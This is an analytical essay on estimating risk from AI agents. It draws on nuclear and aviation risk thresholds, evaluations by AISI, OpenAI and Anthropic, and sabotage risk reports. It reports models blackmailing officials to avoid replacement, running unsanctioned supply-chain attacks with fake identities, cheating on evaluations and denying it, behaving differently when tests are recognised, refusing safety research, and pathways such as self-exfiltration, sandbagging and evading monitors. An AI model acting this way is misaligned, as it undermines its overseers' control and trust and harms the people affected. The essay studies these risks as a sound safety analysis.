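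The models also leave out most of the adaptation that worried the 2011 committee. They don't include new defenses, and each follows one path through the attack, so a blocked attacker mostly gives up. If he had a second, independent path and each had a 20% chance of succeeding, his overall chance would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology that the model also doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, though more people would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed.

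### Loss of control

In those models a criminal is the adversary and the AI is his tool. Murray and colleagues believe their method should also work for loss of control, because it too involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Carlucci and colleagues considered the method for their study of a coding agent and rejected it, for three reasons:

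- Nobody has an established way to divide loss-of-control scenarios into steps that analysts can measure, as MITRE ATT&CK does for cyberattacks.
- No catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so there is no historical rate.
- Tests of propensity are still too immature to supply reliable figures.

Jakub Kryś of SaferAI worked on both this study and the cyberattack models, so the objection comes partly from someone who knows the method well.

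Even without a historical rate, a period with no events puts a loose upper limit on how often they occur. If n years pass without an event, we can rule out rates above roughly 3/n a year with 95% confidence. After three years without a catastrophe, we can therefore rule out only rates above about one a year, a limit too high to be reassuring.

The weakness of propensity tests may be harder to overcome. SaferAI's risk models convert a benchmark score into a probability, so they depend on the score being accurate. Murray and colleagues note that if testers fail to bring out an AI's full ability, or the AI deliberately underperforms, every estimate that uses the score will be too low. They expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others. In a study of criminals this is a technical problem, but a study of a misaligned agent relies on evidence produced by the agent it is assessing.

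In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) divided this kind of incident into five steps. An agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes its test environment, gets usable access to another system, keeps that access, and avoids detection until it has done harm. The researchers multiplied the probabilities of the five steps and simulated 100,000 runs for each of four sets of controls.

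| Controls | Runs that ended in an outside incident |
|---|---|
| All weak | 2.50% |
| Strong network isolation, others weak | 1.87% |
| Strong monitoring, others weak | 1.09% |
| All strong | 0.30% |

Ozer and colleagues chose all the inputs themselves and say that the percentages have no meaning outside the model. They put more weight on how the sets of controls ranked. When they varied every coefficient by up to 25% in either direction, the full set of controls came out best in all 300 trials, and the weak set came out worst.

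That test is less demanding than it looks, because stronger controls always reduce risk in the equations, and changing a coefficient by 25% can't reverse its direction. The full set of controls was therefore almost certain to rank first. The advantage of monitoring over isolation is more interesting, but it also partly reflects the model's design, since monitoring affects two of the five steps and isolation only one.

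Ozer and colleagues also compared their results with an experiment in which language models tampered with their own rewards in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.137%. They concluded that their model was not obviously out of line with this figure, though they acknowledged that the settings were very different. However, their figure for weak controls is about eighteen times higher, and a wide range of other inputs would have given results that seemed just as acceptable.

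They describe their model as a simplified version of adversarial risk analysis with fixed probabilities, which leaves out adaptation. In the real incident, agents that got stuck searched for other routes and shared what they found. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Because each simulated run is independent, the model doesn't capture how one agent's discovery could raise the chances for all the rest.

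Other researchers ask for less precision. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues published a method called probabilistic risk assessment for AI. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), assessors systematically review a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of action and areas of impact, trace paths from these to harm, and assign each path to a broad band of risk. The bands for likelihood and severity span orders of magnitude. This suits weak evidence better than a figure like 2.498%, but the agent that chooses when to act could still be placed in the wrong band, because its estimate could move from 0.09 to 4.5.

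Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues explain that classical probabilistic assessment is poorly suited to general-purpose AI in open-ended settings because it assumes analysts can identify most kinds of failure beforehand. They call the banded method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, and it sets out open questions instead of testing the method.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) combines written scenarios with a simple model from insurance, in which the total loss is the sum of a random number of events, each with its own cost. The model assumes that events occur at a constant average rate. Insurers can often accept this assumption for house fires, but it is harder to accept for AI agents, whose abilities may change with each new AI model.

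Analysts can check a risk score against outcomes if the outcomes are simulated. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a test of whether a score can predict failures in contained scenarios, since nobody can safely observe real ones. The scenarios include agents pursuing hidden goals and agents cooperating to get around restrictions. A score that predicted these failures would help rank models by risk. An analyst would still need to know how often such situations arise in a real company, and whether the models behave the same way there, to convert the score into losses per year.

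Analysts can also avoid estimating how likely an agent is to turn against its operators. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the safety case for an imaginary company called RobotCorp assumes that the AI is misaligned, so it depends on whether monitoring and other controls would detect harmful actions or the company could recover from them. The Air Force similarly ignores the chance that anyone will attempt an attack. With this approach, the database company would set c(t) to its maximum and decide whether the loss is tolerable. However, a company that assumes the worst about every agent will pay for some safeguards it never needs.

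### Where to draw the line

After estimating a risk, a company still has to decide whether it is low enough to accept. Nuclear regulators have used several kinds of cut-off. In the early 1960s, U.S. regulators judged proposed reactor sites by the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident they considered believable. They estimated how much radiation would reach people nearby and did not require protection against anything worse. Like Haugen and Rausand's worst credible scenario, this method is weak because it depends entirely on what experts find believable and ignores accidents they consider slightly too implausible.

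Regulators then developed sets of design-basis events. When engineers design a plant's safety systems, they must assume that these accidents, such as the break of a large cooling pipe, will happen. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) explains that regulators originally required layers of protection against such foreseen accidents without explicitly considering how likely each one was.

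Some of the worst accidents fell outside the design basis. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted, although no large pipe had broken. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the tsunami was more than twice as high as the plant's design allowed for. It flooded most of the backup generators, which were redundant but vulnerable to the same wave.

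These accidents showed that a series of small failures can be as dangerous as one large break, and that a plant needs some way to limit the damage from events its designers ruled out. The database company could similarly keep an offline copy of the order history, even if the analysts have found no credible scenario in which both the database and its ordinary backups disappear.

After Three Mile Island, U.S. regulators made more use of probabilities. By 1986 they had set a benchmark that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than one in a million per year of reactor operation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours for faults that would prevent a safe landing. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one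 in a million as broadly acceptable.

Nobody can confirm such low frequencies by observation alone. Under the 3/n rule, regulators would need about three million reactor-years without a large release to verify the American benchmark. They rely instead on models of tested components. Saltini and Pan note that regulators kept the layers of protection because these models handle human and organizational failures poorly.

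A frequency limit also needs to apply to the total risk. If analysts may ignore any scenario rarer than one in a million, they can divide a scenario with a frequency of three in a million into five equally likely variants and ignore them all.

For deliberate attacks, regulators use a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, skills and any help from insiders. It sets a standard for defenders without requiring an estimate of how often such attackers will come. The National Research Council lists it as the Energy Department's existing approach to securing the nuclear weapons complex. The Council's 2011 committee thought the attack scenarios behind the security plans were too narrow and asked for a broader range. But a broader range of threats costs more to defend against, and the Council also reported that security costs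 had risen at an unsustainable rate after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

A developer could write a design basis threat for its own agent, specifying, for example, that the agent can read any internal document, can tell when people are watching and will cooperate with other copies of itself. The laboratory in Carlucci and colleagues' study already has a rough version for people, since it protects itself against unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated ones.

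AI developers mostly use a different kind of cut-off, the capability threshold, which is a level of ability that triggers particular safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that these thresholds use capability as a substitute for the likelihood and severity of harm. Many organizations also judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. If a developer compares its model with its rivals' models, the accepted level of risk can rise with every release.

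*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for leaving its risk tolerance implicit in such thresholds, and recommends that it state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. The law doesn't yet require this. Jackson and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modeling but doesn't define what that means.

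Saltini and Pan suggest that countries using military AI could agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million a year, whatever mix of people and AI they use. Analysts would draw an event tree for each starting event, such as an AI system falsely reporting an incoming attack, and add up the results. Using the total prevents analysts from making the risk look smaller by splitting it into several scenarios. Saltini and Pan concede that countries may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or may decide that even one in ten million is too high. Their example also treats the AI as unreliable rather than adversarial, so the estimate could be far too low if the system could tell when the checks on it were weakest.

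The database company would face the same difficulty with a much looser limit, such as 0.1 losses a year. With the extra engineers on call, an agent that acts at arbitrary times would cause 0.09 losses a year, which is within the limit, but an agent that waits for an hour when no engineer is on call could cause up to 4.5.

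## Experiments on what agents can do and choose to do

The estimate for the database agent started from an invented figure of five attempts a year to delete a table that someone still needs. An experiment could replace part of that guess with a measurement. The company could give the agent a copy of the database, plant an instruction in one of the support tickets, and run the same clean-up task a few hundred times. It would also need to run the task just as often with a harmless ticket, because the agent might delete the order history even without the attacker's instruction.

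Testers measure technical feasibility, or what an agent can do, by telling it to attack and giving it plenty of time. A test of propensity, or how readily the agent attacks, has to leave out that instruction, because an agent that attacks on request is only doing its task.

### Breaking into a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested what three OpenAI models could do on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had passed a security review and nobody had planted a way in. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login details, and was asked to obtain the scrambled password of an administrator in the research department.

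Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

On the Air Force's scales, these runs are good evidence of technical feasibility but provide very little evidence about completion without intervention. The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to attacks, and 15 hours would give a security team far more time to respond than a single deletion command does. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows's defenses. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that they should have had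 to break into first.

Sol's failures are weaker evidence than Astra's successes, because AISI acknowledges that better tools, a bigger budget or human help could improve the results. Even so, the comparison is a real example of a new model making a feasibility rating outdated.

### Models under pressure

In June 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of what models do without any instruction to cause harm. They placed 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. They gave each model a harmless business goal, then either had the company plan to replace the model with an updated version or gave the company a new direction that conflicted with the model's goal.

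Lynch and colleagues found that, in at least some cases, models from every developer in the study blackmailed officials, leaked information to competitors or did something similar when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goals. The researchers called this agentic misalignment. The models often disobeyed direct orders not to behave this way. The researchers had seen no evidence of agentic misalignment in real use.

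The study showed that a model can act against its operator even if nobody has hijacked it or given it a harmful goal. This makes the example of the agent with the storage bills more plausible. But the researchers left the models only one way to succeed, while a real office nearly always has others, such as raising the matter with a manager.

Critics of such studies also point out that researchers find alarming behavior by searching for it, and that the behavior may have an innocent explanation. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* gives the example of a model that deletes important material because its instructions conflict or it has misunderstood them. Researchers can try to separate the explanations by changing one feature of the situation and checking whether the behavior changes.

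Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this on a large scale at AISI. They built 11 workplace scenarios, some adapted from the 2025 study, and tested 23 models on them, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one scenario, an assistant chooses which messages the chief executive should see and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, an AI security analyst can fail to report an incident in which an AI system copied itself out of the company.

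The first versions of these scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned behavior, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. This suggests that such behavior is fairly hard to trigger. It doesn't show that models have improved since 2025, because the scenarios differ and the 23 models included older ones. Much of the behavior the researchers eventually observed was also milder than blackmail.

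Revising a scenario until it works can also distort the results. Suppose researchers try fifty versions of a story in which a model faces replacement, keep the one that produced the most sabotage, and then remove the threat of replacement. The sabotage rate will probably fall whatever they remove, because the chosen version's high rate was partly luck. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their revisions on random combinations of conditions and on randomly chosen models.

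They varied twelve features of the scenarios independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing ends of its own, such as a threat of replacement or the prospect of human review. The other six included the wording of instructions, the amount of irrelevant text and the date. From 628,653 runs, the researchers estimated how much each feature contributed:

odds of an unsanctioned action = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

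Here b is the starting level for a given model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one feature. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a rate of 2% to about 3% and a rate of 50% to 60%.

The strongest strategic features were giving the model an explicit goal and making that goal conflict with what the people around it wanted. AISI estimates these effects at roughly a factor of 1.5. When either had a clear effect in a given model and scenario, it increased unsanctioned behavior 92% of the time, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single scenario. More capable models also tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, though they varied widely.

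Overall, strategic features explained slightly more than half of the variation that the twelve features could account for. The figure for most models was between 30% and 70%, and AISI acknowledges that choosing different features might have changed the split. Whether the harmful action would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models do not single-mindedly pursue an outcome, although the researchers had made this feature less obvious than the threats and conflicts.

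Some of the behavior counted as unsanctioned also had an innocent explanation. In a scenario about buying computer chips, the newest Claude models almost always sent an email as asked when there was no goal conflict, but often stopped to ask the user for clarification when there was one. The researchers counted this as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent, but many employers would prefer an assistant that asks.

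Telling a model not to act in ways people would disapprove of was among the most effective changes. The database company could add that instruction for free, but it should expect the instruction only to make a deletion less likely, whereas revoking a credential can make one impossible.

### Simulated supply-chain attacks

In a supply-chain attack, an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other organizations install. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would do this when its only instruction was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Language models simulated the whole environment, so no action reached a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI ran the test without the filters that normally block such attacks.

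GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear instructions can't explain all of the behavior.

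Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An STPA analyst would see a fault in the control structure as well as in the model, because asking for approval only protects against harm if someone with authority answers.

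OpenAI reported the opposite ranking from a test it built using lessons from the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task in which it could go beyond its permitted target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI for including this result in its launch announcement but leaving the less flattering independent findings to the accompanying safety document.

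Both results could be right, because the tests presented different temptations. A developer that has just had an incident will probably train its next model to avoid that kind of failure, so Astra may have learned to avoid it without becoming safer in other situations. A company choosing between the two models therefore shouldn't rely on either ranking alone.

The evidence closest to the database example comes from OpenAI's tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings, which resemble that example more than a hacking exercise does. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the result, says that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in these settings, including ones that lose data.

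Models also misbehave in tests not designed to tempt them. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, every model sometimes tried to cheat by taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to succeed. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often failed to admit it when questioned afterward, so checking the logs is more reliable than asking an agent what it did. The methods varied widely between models, and AISI concluded that the details of training substantially affect cheating, along with raw ability.

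### Agents in a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) studied six agents without scripting the situations in advance. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines, with their own storage, email accounts, chat channels and unrestricted shell access. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes trying to break them.

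In the eleven case studies, some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information or ran destructive commands. In several of the studies, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the system's state contradicted the report.

In one case, a researcher gave a fictional password to Ash, an agent she didn't own, and asked it to keep the password secret. She then asked Ash to delete the email containing the password, but it had no tool for deleting a single message. When she kept pressing, Ash raised the option of resetting the whole email account and asked her to confirm. She did, and Ash disabled its email client without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

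Ash asked for confirmation before a drastic step, but it asked the person who wanted the step taken rather than its owner, who had the authority to refuse. The same could happen at the database company if the agent responded to a suspicious ticket by asking the customer who sent it whether to go ahead.

In another failure, which involved no attacker, an agent instructed to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. Shapira and colleagues also found that the agents rarely acted on their own initiative and usually asked people for detailed instructions. The study is therefore better evidence about errors and manipulation than about agents pursuing their own aims.

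The researchers did not try to estimate failure rates. They argued that one concrete counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, which is true for the system they tested. The security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, warns against giving untrusted people direct access, and the researchers did not follow it. A company that follows the advice would avoid some of these failures, but an agent that reads tickets from the public would still be exposed to strangers.

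### From a test result to a rate

One harmful run is enough to show that a scenario is possible in the conditions tested. To estimate how often it would happen in use, the company needs to know how often those conditions arise:

harmful actions per year = N × q × r × s

N is the number of tasks, q is the share of tasks that give the agent an opportunity to do harm, r is the share of those opportunities in which it tries, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. Experiments can estimate r and s. They can't estimate q, because the tester creates the opportunity in every run.

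Suppose the agent performs 10,000 tasks a year, r is 0.3 and s is 0.5. If one task in a thousand involves a ticket with a planted instruction, the result is 1.5 harmful actions a year. If only one task in 100,000 does, the result is 0.015. The experiment is compatible with both rates, so the company would have to check its tickets to find out which is closer.

For a test with no harmful actions, the company can use the 3/n rule, counting runs instead of years. If the agent acts harmfully with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that this record can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

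(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The table applies the limit to an agent that performs 10,000 tasks a year.

| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Harmful actions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

If every harmful action led to a loss, the company would need 300,000 clean runs to show that it meets its limit of 0.1 losses a year. It would need fewer if a safeguard stopped most attempts, which is one reason to test the safeguards along with the agent.

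The formula also helps in interpreting small tests. If AISI ran every model in the supply-chain test the same number of times, 48 is the smallest number of runs that could produce both 29.2% and 6.3%. With 48 runs, GPT-5.5's result of zero incidents would be compatible with an underlying rate of about 6%, nearly the same as Sol's.

The limit holds only if the test runs are a fair sample of the agent's real work. Running one scenario a thousand times measures the agent's behavior mainly in that scenario. In the extreme case, where a model always misbehaves in some scenarios and never in others, a hundred runs of each of ten scenarios count as only ten observations, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 26%.

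Refusals also reduce the number of useful runs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no confirmed sabotage by four models working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, but two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with safety research. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so if 200 of 300 runs ended in refusal, the remaining 100 would support an upper limit of 3% on the rate of sabotage instead of 1%.

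### When a model may recognize the test

A test is also a poor sample of a model's behavior if the model recognizes the test and acts differently as a result. In one experiment, Lynch and colleagues told Claude to assess whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. The runs that seemed real to Claude may have differed in other ways, so its belief may not have caused the difference. Still, the finding is a good reason to doubt a clean result from a model that may have recognized the test.

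To see how much this could matter, suppose a model recognizes a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those. Suppose also that in real use it behaves as it does in the tests it fails to recognize. Only the unrecognized runs then count, so the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − a)n)

With 300 clean runs and no recognition, the limit is 1%. If the model recognizes 90% of the tests, the limit is 10%, and if it recognizes all of them, the runs set no limit. Testers can count the runs in which a model's written reasoning mentions a test, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so the count gives only a minimum for the share of tests recognized.

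Järviniemi and colleagues counted such remarks in models whose reasoning they could read, and found the highest rates in the newest Claude models. A goal conflict or a threat to the model at most doubled the odds of a remark, although the researchers had expected these dramatic elements to reveal the test. Less conspicuous features, such as whether the model's actions would have any effect, mattered about as much, so removing the dramatic elements would probably not have hidden the test.

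This is also a reason to rely less on comparisons between conditions. A goal conflict affects recognition as well as behavior, so part of its measured effect may come from the model treating the scenario differently. A comparison would still reveal what drives the behavior if recognition lowered every rate by the same factor.

A model that takes a scenario for a game may do things in it that it wouldn't do to real people, so simulations could overstate how often it would do them in reality. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its supply-chain result. But a model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation can do real harm. Anthropic reports four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. AISI reports that, in its own tests, agents deliberately given internet access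 took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge.

Making tests more realistic is the most obvious remedy, but an agent with a shell can explore its surroundings and may find signs that it is being tested. When AISI ran an OpenClaw agent in an isolated test environment, the agent identified both AISI and one of the human operators, despite AISI's countermeasures. The database company has an advantage because it can test its agent on a recent copy of its own systems, with real tickets and ordinary tasks. It would still have to remove the agent's access to live systems, which the agent might notice.

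Researchers can also search a model's internal activity for a pattern that distinguishes tests from real work, suppress it, and run the test again. If harmful actions then become more common, the original clean result depended partly on the model recognizing the test. If nothing changes, the result is somewhat more convincing, but the researchers may have found the wrong pattern, and suppressing it may have affected the model in other ways. In its safety document for Astra, OpenAI also stresses the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's written reasoning.

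Another option is to keep monitoring agents after testing ends. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before using the model more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviors emerged only during monitored internal use, because long tasks on networked systems were hard to reproduce in such a short review.

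## Risk assessments that treat the AI as a possible saboteur

Before a developer lets a new model work on its own code and research, it has to judge whether the model might sabotage them. No single test can settle that, so Anthropic has begun to write risk reports, which combine test results, experience with earlier models and arguments about safeguards into a judgment about specific pathways to sabotage. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote that they knew of no similar document from another leading developer. They avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that the company had met a risk level set in advance, when they were only describing the level they saw.

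### Nine pathways and three general claims

Anthropic (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when the work began. It defined sabotage risk as the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excluded lesser faults, such as flattering users, and cases in which people intend the harm. Two of the three routes to the lost order history, the planted ticket and the honest mistake, are therefore out of scope. The third, in which an agent deletes records to lower the storage bill, involves the kind of behavior the report assessed, but one company's lost orders are far from a catastrophe.

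Each of the nine pathways ends in an intermediate outcome, such as a corrupted safety experiment, that could make a disaster more likely later. Anthropic concentrated on its own internal use of the model because its models get powerful access earliest there, with large amounts of computing power within reach.

Three general claims weigh against most of the pathways:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
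- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next, although it may act badly in rare, isolated contexts.

For the first claim, Anthropic pointed to failures such as mistakes in two-digit arithmetic and attempts to receive payments at account numbers the model had invented. For the second, it used SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model an ordinary task along with a harmful side task to complete unnoticed. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Evidence for the third claim came mainly from an audit that used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model.

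Anthropic then rated each pathway by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be. The first two claims are reasons to doubt that the model could complete a difficult pathway. A pathway that requires many actions in unrelated settings would need a persistent goal, which the third claim makes unlikely. The claims are least reassuring about a pathway that requires only a single, simple act.

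These ratings partly resemble the Air Force's. Difficulty corresponds to technical feasibility, and monitoring affects whether an attack could be completed without intervention. But the Air Force ignores the chance that anyone will attempt an attack, whereas Anthropic lowers its risk estimate to account for the chance that the model won't try.

The table below gives the strength of each reason for reassurance in the pilot. An arrow marks a change in the February 2026 report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

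| Pathway | How often, how hard | Unlikely to try | Monitoring | Other moderate or strong factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly underperform on safety research | Often, easy | Strong | Weak | Limited reliance on AI → none |
| Sabotage a few key safety experiments | Rarely, hard | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| Hide weaknesses in code for later models to use | Rarely, hard | Moderate | Moderate | Standard security |
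| Poison the training data of later models | Sometimes, moderate | Strong | Moderate | None |
| Leak the developer's secrets | Rarely, easy | Moderate | Weak | None → pathway no longer listed |
| Copy itself to an outside server and operate there | Rarely, hard | Moderate | Strong → moderate | Limited stakes, security, limited ability → limited stakes, high odds of detection |
| Run unmonitored inside the developer for days or longer | Sometimes, hard | Moderate | Weak | Limited ability → none |
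| Sabotage research at another AI developer | Varies | Moderate | Moderate | Limited use there → none |
| Skew decisions in a major government | Often, moderate | Strong | Moderate → weak | Limited access |

Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It gave no probability because its staff didn't think anyone understood the pathways well enough to agree on one. It also wasn't confident in any ranking of the pathways by expected harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the report describes scenarios but gives only a verbal label instead of likelihoods.

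The report is more precise about when its conclusion would expire than about the risk itself, which it calls "very low". Anthropic listed circumstances that would call the conclusion into doubt, such as a new model whose reasoning has improved by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace, or a deployment in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does. Under these conditions, the conclusion extended to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. An outsider can't check whether the risk is very low, but could in principle check how many staff can see what the model does.

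### The argument about leaks

The pathway Anthropic was least able to rule out is a leak, in which Opus 4 posts internal documents or code on the open internet. This would take little skill and would need to happen only a few times. It could contribute to catastrophe by weakening Anthropic, which could then do less to make AI safe. This reasoning depends on Anthropic's openly stated assumption that its success reduces catastrophic risk on balance. A reader who rejects that assumption would have no reason to count the leak as a route to catastrophe.

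Anthropic's main reassurance was that Opus 4 probably wouldn't try to leak information. In simulations, it had leaked information only in extreme cases, such as when executives knowingly let thousands of people suffer serious poisoning to protect the share price. Anthropic also ran a small test with 11 scenarios and ten runs of each. The model, working under instructions like those of the company's coding tool, came across documents that appeared to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer, and it didn't send the data out in any of the runs.

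By the 3/n rule, 110 clean runs rule out a leak rate above about 2.7% in these scenarios. If the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the runs amount to only 11 observations, and the upper limit rises to about 24%. Anthropic rated this as moderate reassurance, which seems fair.

The other four factors were weak. By default, the coding tool asks users to approve unfamiliar commands, but Anthropic didn't apply such precautions consistently. Anthropic divided up access to sensitive information, but most technical employees, and agents with the same access, could still collect a great deal of it. Early attempts would probably fail visibly, because agents of that generation often struggled outside a single computer or codebase. Anthropic also investigates leaks, which may deter an employee who fears losing a job but gives an agent much less reason to hold back.

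Anthropic judged a leak the most likely of the nine pathways to lead to a significant incident, but thought it would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways. The low rating therefore depends more on the consequence than on the likelihood. The database company can't use the same argument for a deletion, which is also a single easy act but would cause the company an immediate loss.

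### Claude Opus 4.6 and later models

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. The model could complete a wide range of tasks that would take a specialist hours, though not reliably, so Anthropic relied less on the model's limited ability and more on evidence about its goals. Anthropic argued that models trained in its usual way are unlikely to pursue dangerous goals consistently, that its tests had found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. It also argued that, with the safeguards in place, limits on the model's ability to reason without writing out its steps and to plan over the long term would make ambitious harm very difficult.

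Some of the claims were stronger than the evidence for them. On SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 completed the side task unnoticed in 18% of attempts while a monitor read its reasoning. Anthropic inferred that a model with this ability and a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". This is true of a model that keeps trying, since five independent attempts would all succeed only about once in 5,000 times, but a single attempt would succeed nearly one time in five.

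Another test measured whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to avoid being caught by spot checks, but Anthropic had clearly failed to bring out the model's full ability and had no confidence in the result. Most of the automated tests of research ability had also become too easy for the model. Anthropic judged its autonomy mainly by surveying 16 staff, none of whom thought it could become a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months.

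Several of the pilot's safeguards had also weakened or were no longer in the table. In 2025, people still took part in every critical step of safety research, so Anthropic thought deliberate underperformance was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for an experiment or a safeguard. It expected this protection to weaken as it automated more of the work, and by February 2026 it no longer listed human participation as a safeguard. The assessment then relied mostly on the judgment that the model wouldn't try to underperform. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic's automated audit had caught seven of ten models that were instructed to behave oddly, and one of the three it missed was quietly underperforming on research.

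The risk rating stayed at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had meanwhile improved some of its evidence with more realistic tests and several weeks of work on the model's internal activity, which may have made up for the losses. But a verbal rating can also be so broad that it stays the same when the risk rises.

Anthropic also widened the threat model to include innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings, but the four claims provide little evidence that such mistakes are rare. Anthropic cited the model's errors, including accidentally deleted files, as indirect evidence that the model was too unreliable to hide a secret goal, though such errors would be a hazard to the database company.

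Anthropic narrowed several statements in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), three days after publishing it. One correction made clear that some passages concerned only risks from failures like those Anthropic had seen in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks.

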